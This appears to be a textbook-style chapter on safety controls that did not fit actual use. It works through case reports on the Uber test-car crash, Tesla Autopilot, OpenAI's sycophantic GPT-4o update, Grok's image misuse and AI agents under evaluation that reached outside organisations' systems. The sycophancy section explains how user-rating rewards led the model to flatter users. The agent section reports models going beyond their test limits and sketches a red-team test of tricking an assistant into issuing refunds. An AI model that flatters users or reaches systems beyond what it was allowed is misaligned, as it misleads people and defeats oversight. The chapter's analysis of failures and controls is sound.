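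The fall was probably not just chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It also remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study had no control group of centres that never introduced the software, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. An obvious possibility is that doctors were busier and may have looked less carefully. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 before. The researchers had no data on how long each examination took.

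Other results are mixed. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more worrying, stayed almost the same. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which could mean that an unusually good period had ended. However, detection fell at all four centres. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, describes a reassuring sign that doctors may learn from the software over time.

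If the loss of skill is real, a trial that began after doctors had grown used to the software could overstate its benefit by comparing it with their weakened performance. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, which was more than the 22.4% without it but less than the 28.4% before the software arrived.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work both with and without AI in a random order. Such a trial should also record how doctors perform before they first use the software. The pharmacy can run a small version of this. It can measure how well its pharmacists answer questions before it introduces the assistant, then have them answer a few each month without seeing the assistant's suggestions. If their scores fall, the pharmacy has to decide whether they could still cope when the assistant is unavailable.

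## Case reports of controls that did not fit the use

A crash rate measures how often a system goes wrong, while an investigation of a particular failure can show how it went wrong and whether the controls suited what people were doing with the system. Such investigations are easier to compare when they cover the same six questions: what use the company declared, what misuse or conditions it could have foreseen, what it built or trained the system to do, whom it relied on to catch mistakes, what it tested, and what it changed afterwards.

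### Uber's fatal test drive

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with a driving system it was still developing, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. This account comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

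Uber had limited its tests in Tempe to speeds of up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads other than highways. Tests could run by day or night, but not in heavy rain or snow. The software would start only on a route that Uber had already mapped. Operators were responsible for checking conditions such as the weather.

Pedestrians on city streets sometimes cross away from marked crossings, and Uber's operators told investigators that they had met such people on test drives. Uber trained the operators for this on a closed course, using motorised dummies that stepped into the road. But it had not designed its software to treat crossing the road as a likely goal for a pedestrian away from a crossing.

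The software could still predict such a crossing from the way a person moved, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. In this crash it never did. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. The main changes were:

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
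| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors therefore detected her in plenty of time, from about 350 feet away. The car would have done well on a test that measured only how early it detected objects.

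When the software finally predicted a collision, it did not brake, because Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added the delay because engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. At 43 mph, a car travels about 63 feet in one second. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though hard braking could have made the impact less severe.

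If thresholds are set by weighing the harm of each kind of error, a car should brake at a fairly low probability of hitting someone, because failing to brake for a pedestrian is much worse than stopping needlessly. The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be technically reasonable in a system expected to make errors. But the delay could make sense only if the operator would reliably brake instead, and the car did not alert her when the delay began.

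### How one inattentive operator became the last control

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

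Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator, which let it run more cars. The operator recorded events on a simpler tablet, but had to look away from the road to use it.

It had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the car's brakes could not prioritize one of two conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its automatic braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but a British research centre that replicated the crash on a closed course also found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

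Uber had a reason for each decision, but each made the company more dependent on the operator, and it did little to check whether she was doing her job. The cars had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine, so it knew before the crash that distraction was a problem.

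The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. This ranking seems to put too much weight on the operator. She was breaking the rules, but the same investigation concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and tend to get worse as failures become rarer. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

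Uber stopped road testing after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 mph. It removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's automatic braking on. It also changed the software to allow for any pedestrian who might be trying to cross the road, and to keep a record of an object's earlier positions. It put two people back in each car, with a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and created a safety department separate from the teams developing the software.

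When Uber simulated the original crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the woman. This is useful evidence that the changes address this crash, but much weaker evidence about others, because the engineers already knew what would happen in the simulation. Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph, so the result might not hold at 45 mph.

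### Tesla Autopilot and drivers who stop watching

Uber paid its operators and could dismiss them, whereas Tesla relied on its customers to supervise Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, is intended for controlled-access highways unless it is used with a separate feature for city streets. The driver is responsible for the car's movement and must pay attention and keep their hands on the wheel at all times.

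While developing Autopilot, Tesla's engineers considered that drivers might be distracted, fall asleep or use the system in unsuitable places, and they tested how it would respond. After a fatal crash in May 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated Autopilot and did not identify a defect trend. NHTSA noted that Tesla had by then added a control that could disable Autopilot for the rest of the drive if the driver ignored warnings.

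The regulator began a new investigation in 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. It closed this investigation in April 2024 with a very different conclusion. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The regulator had reviewed 956 reported crashes and excluded 489 of them, because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The other 467 fell into three groups:

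| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the car hit a vehicle, object or person that an attentive driver could have responded to | 211 |
| The car left a slippery road | 145 |
| The driver switched off the steering assistance by accident, and the car left the road | 111 |

The crashes in the largest group killed 14 people. For 109 of these crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

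Those drivers had passed Tesla's engagement checks. The checks were a proxy for attention, and a driver could pass them without watching the road well enough to notice a lorry turning across it. If Tesla had judged the control by how many drivers passed, it could have concluded that the control was working.

The design may also have encouraged drivers to do less of the driving. When a driver adjusted the steering in another maker's car, the lane-keeping assistance paused and then resumed. Autopilot resisted the driver's input and then switched off its steering, but left the cruise control on. A driver who nudged the wheel could therefore believe the car was still steering when it wasn't. In the detailed part of the analysis, investigators found 55 crashes of this kind, 43 of them less than five seconds after the steering had switched off. Analysts use STPA to look for this type of accident.

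NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control. Other manufacturers mostly chose words such as "assist". Drivers may infer a system's purpose from its name and never read the manual.

### Tesla's position and the recall

Tesla recalled just over two million cars in December 2023, including every model it had equipped with Autopilot up to that month. In its filing, Tesla wrote that it did not concur with the analysis by the regulator, NHTSA, and was acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. But it acknowledged that, in certain circumstances, the system's controls may not be sufficient to prevent drivers from misusing it. NHTSA later wrote that its own analysis aligned with this conclusion, though Tesla continued to emphasise that the driver operates the car.

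Tesla's argument has some force, because the drivers had agreed to supervise and many had plenty of time to brake. It would be stronger if the misuse had been surprising. A company that sells a product to two million customers has to plan for wet roads, and it also has to plan for inattention if it expects some of those customers to stop watching.

The recall was a software update that made the visual warnings more prominent, simplified switching the system on and off, and suspended drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. It also added checks for drivers using the system away from controlled-access highways. According to the filing, these controls were meant to "further encourage" drivers to meet their responsibility. Tesla could have enforced its declared use more directly by blocking Autosteer on other roads, though this would have taken away a feature many customers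 were using.

NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another the same day to find out whether the recall had worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and concerns from preliminary tests of updated cars. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and a driver could easily reverse it. If drivers can decline a safeguard against inattention, it is least likely to help those who need it most.

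By January 2026, NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) listed 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars as remedied, or 98.8%. That is an excellent rate for a recall, but it measures how many cars received the software, not whether their drivers now watch the road.

A separate investigation concerns Full Self-Driving, another Tesla driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines whether the system can detect that poor visibility has degraded its performance and warn the driver appropriately. The regulator escalated the investigation in March 2026. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes in conditions such as fog. Tesla told the regulator that newer software would have prevented three of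 the nine crashes. The company now calls the system Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

An attentive driver might compensate when the sun blinds a camera, but only if she knows it has happened. Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, so the system has to detect from the poor images themselves that it is no longer in conditions where it works well.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the company had trained and tested the update.

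OpenAI declared a very broad use for ChatGPT. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company wanted ChatGPT to help people explore ideas and make decisions, and that 500 million people used it each week. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in this model for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could stop a release. Better brainstorming would not have helped, because the company had already identified the hazard.

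OpenAI trains its models by rewarding some answers more than others, using several signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how changes that look harmless separately can tip the balance. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have a share w of the total weight, the flattering answer wins when:

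0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w, or w > 1/3

Suppose three teams each propose a change that raises w by 12 percentage points from zero. With any one change, the honest answer stays comfortably ahead. With all three, w reaches 36% and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI had tested its changes individually before combining them, and each had looked beneficial.

The company also tested the combined model, with generally good results in automated evaluations and in an A/B test that gave the new version to a small share of users. But the measures in its A/B tests include thumbs-up ratings and people's preferences between answers, which are close to the signal that the update had added to training. If users reward flattery, it will score well in both training and the test.

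People who tested the model by hand provided a more independent check. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem and some were more concerned about its tone. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. In this case the users were not malicious, and many probably liked the answers they received. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that research part of its release process. Its strongest controls therefore targeted a different kind of unwanted use from the one that occurred.

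After the release, OpenAI monitored early use and changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the harm. The full withdrawal began on Monday and took about 24 hours. OpenAI could respond this quickly only because it runs the model on its own servers, whereas a developer that had published the weights could not have recalled them.

OpenAI then changed its release rule. It said that problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a launch, even if the evidence came from proxy measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It also promised evaluations for sycophancy and, in some cases, an extra round of testing with volunteers. The new rule would have let the testers' concerns stop this update, but it does not specify how strong they must be, so the same managers could presumably still decide that slight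 unease was not enough.

OpenAI also revised its view of what people use ChatGPT for. It had noticed that they were seeking deeply personal advice from it much more than they had a year earlier, and said it would now treat this use with great care. The mental-health tests it described in October 2025 extended this change.

### Grok and misuse that was already familiar

In early 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. This was predictable without a new method of hazard analysis, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed non-consensual intimate images in March 2024.

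xAI added restrictions in stages after the misuse had begun. Working in stages is sensible when a developer doesn't know what people will do with a feature, because each stage provides evidence for the next. It is a poor way to deal with a harm that is both predictable and hard to reverse, since someone whose altered picture has spread gains little from a filter that arrives a week later. The safer order would be to start with strict limits and relax them if tests show that honest users need more freedom.

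The people most at risk from an image editor may never use it. A use case that lists only the customer and the task, "edit a photograph as requested", leaves out the person in the photograph. Limiting the editor to identified customers might deter some misuse, but the person in the photograph would still have no say. Such misuse also led the EU to adopt a ban on AI-made intimate images.

### AI agents that reached outside their tests

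The Uber car was on a test drive when it killed someone, and the test put everybody on the street at risk. Tests of AI agents can also affect outsiders. In 2026, agents that developers were evaluating reached the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published reports on the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic reported incidents involving its own models.

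These incidents are a reason to treat testing as a separate use. An evaluation has its own task, operating conditions and permitted actions, which may be more dangerous than the product's. Developers often write a use case for the finished product and regard the evaluation as a way of checking it. Evaluators sometimes remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. They then can't count on the model to refuse, so the limits around it have to be stronger.

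Suppose the pharmacy wants to test whether someone can talk its assistant into issuing improper refunds. If testers use the live order system, a successful attempt will send out real money. They could instead use a copy of the system with invented customers, block all connections the test doesn't need, and have the copy reject any payment. Someone with the authority to stop the test immediately should also be alerted if the assistant tries to reach anything outside the copy.

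Such monitoring needs someone to review the recordings. Uber's cameras recorded what its operators were doing, but this could not prevent the crash because hardly anyone was watching the footage.

### The answers compared

The Uber, Tesla and OpenAI cases can be set side by side:

| Question | Uber test car | Tesla Autopilot | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| What use did the company declare? | Road tests on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph, with an operator | Driver assistance, with Autosteer mainly for controlled-access highways and a driver always attentive | General help with ideas and decisions |
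| What could it have foreseen? | Pedestrians away from crossings; operators using phones | Inattentive drivers; use on unsuitable roads | Flattery; people seeking personal advice |
| What did it build, train for or measure? | Smooth driving with few false alarms | Lane-keeping and distance control, with checks on drivers' engagement | Several reward signals, including a new one from user ratings |
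| Whom did it rely on to catch mistakes? | One operator, whose supervisors rarely reviewed the video | The customer | Expert testers, whose doubts did not stop the release |
| What did it test? | The system itself, on public roads | Responses to distracted or sleeping drivers, among other things | General behaviour, direct harms and user preferences, but not sycophancy |
| What did it change? | Braking, path prediction, number of operators, supervision and speed | Warnings, extra checks and suspensions | Release rule, tests and attention to personal advice |

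In all three cases, the company knew about the problem before the harm occurred. Uber trained operators for people crossing the road, Tesla tested for inattention, and OpenAI discussed sycophancy. A hazard list would have included each problem, but the companies had not made sure that a control addressed it or that their measurements would reveal a control that didn't work.

### Mechanisms, frequencies and hindsight

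A good investigation of even one crash can show how a system failed and prove that such a failure is possible. The Uber records, timed to a tenth of a second, show that the software lost track of the woman's path each time it reclassified her.

The fatal crash during Uber's self-driving tests does not establish the true death rate per trip or how often poorly matched controls lead to deaths. A clean record before the crash could not have established that the tests were safe either. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and by the rule of three, even 50,000 trips without a death would rule out only a rate above about one in 17,000 trips.

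The 467 Tesla crashes have a similar limitation. They leave out drivers who looked away without crashing and those whom Autopilot saved from a mistake. NHTSA also found that Tesla did not know about every crash, because its cars mostly reported those that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. The regulator therefore avoided a simple comparison of crash rates and relied partly on what had happened in each crash. Its evidence supports the finding that the controls let inattentive drivers carry on, but showing that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall would require a comparison like the one for Waymo.

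The failures in case reports are also not typical, because investigators study deaths more closely than near misses and companies choose how much to publish. OpenAI deserves credit for describing its own bad decision, but outsiders have only its account of what the testers said and how strongly.

Knowing the outcome makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Suppose OpenAI's testers had felt uneasy about eight of the last 20 updates, and two of those eight were the only ones that turned out badly. Their unease would be a valuable signal, but stopping every update they felt uneasy about would block three good updates for each bad one. If they had felt uneasy only about the two bad updates, ignoring them would be much harder to defend. Readers cannot tell from an account of a single update which of these cases applies.

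The same problem affects judgements about what was foreseeable. An investigator traces the events that led to one crash, but the engineers had to consider thousands of possible sequences of events in advance. Evidence that a company knew about a hazard at the time, such as Uber's training with dummies or its records of operators using phones, is therefore much more convincing than an investigator's opinion that it should have known.

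The pharmacy can guard against hindsight bias by starting a log before anything goes wrong. Each time someone raises a concern about a release, the team would record the concern, the decision and the reason for it, and add the outcome a few months later. The log should include warnings that came to nothing. After 50 entries, the pharmacy would have some idea of how often its pharmacists' doubts are right, and could decide how much evidence to require before overruling them.
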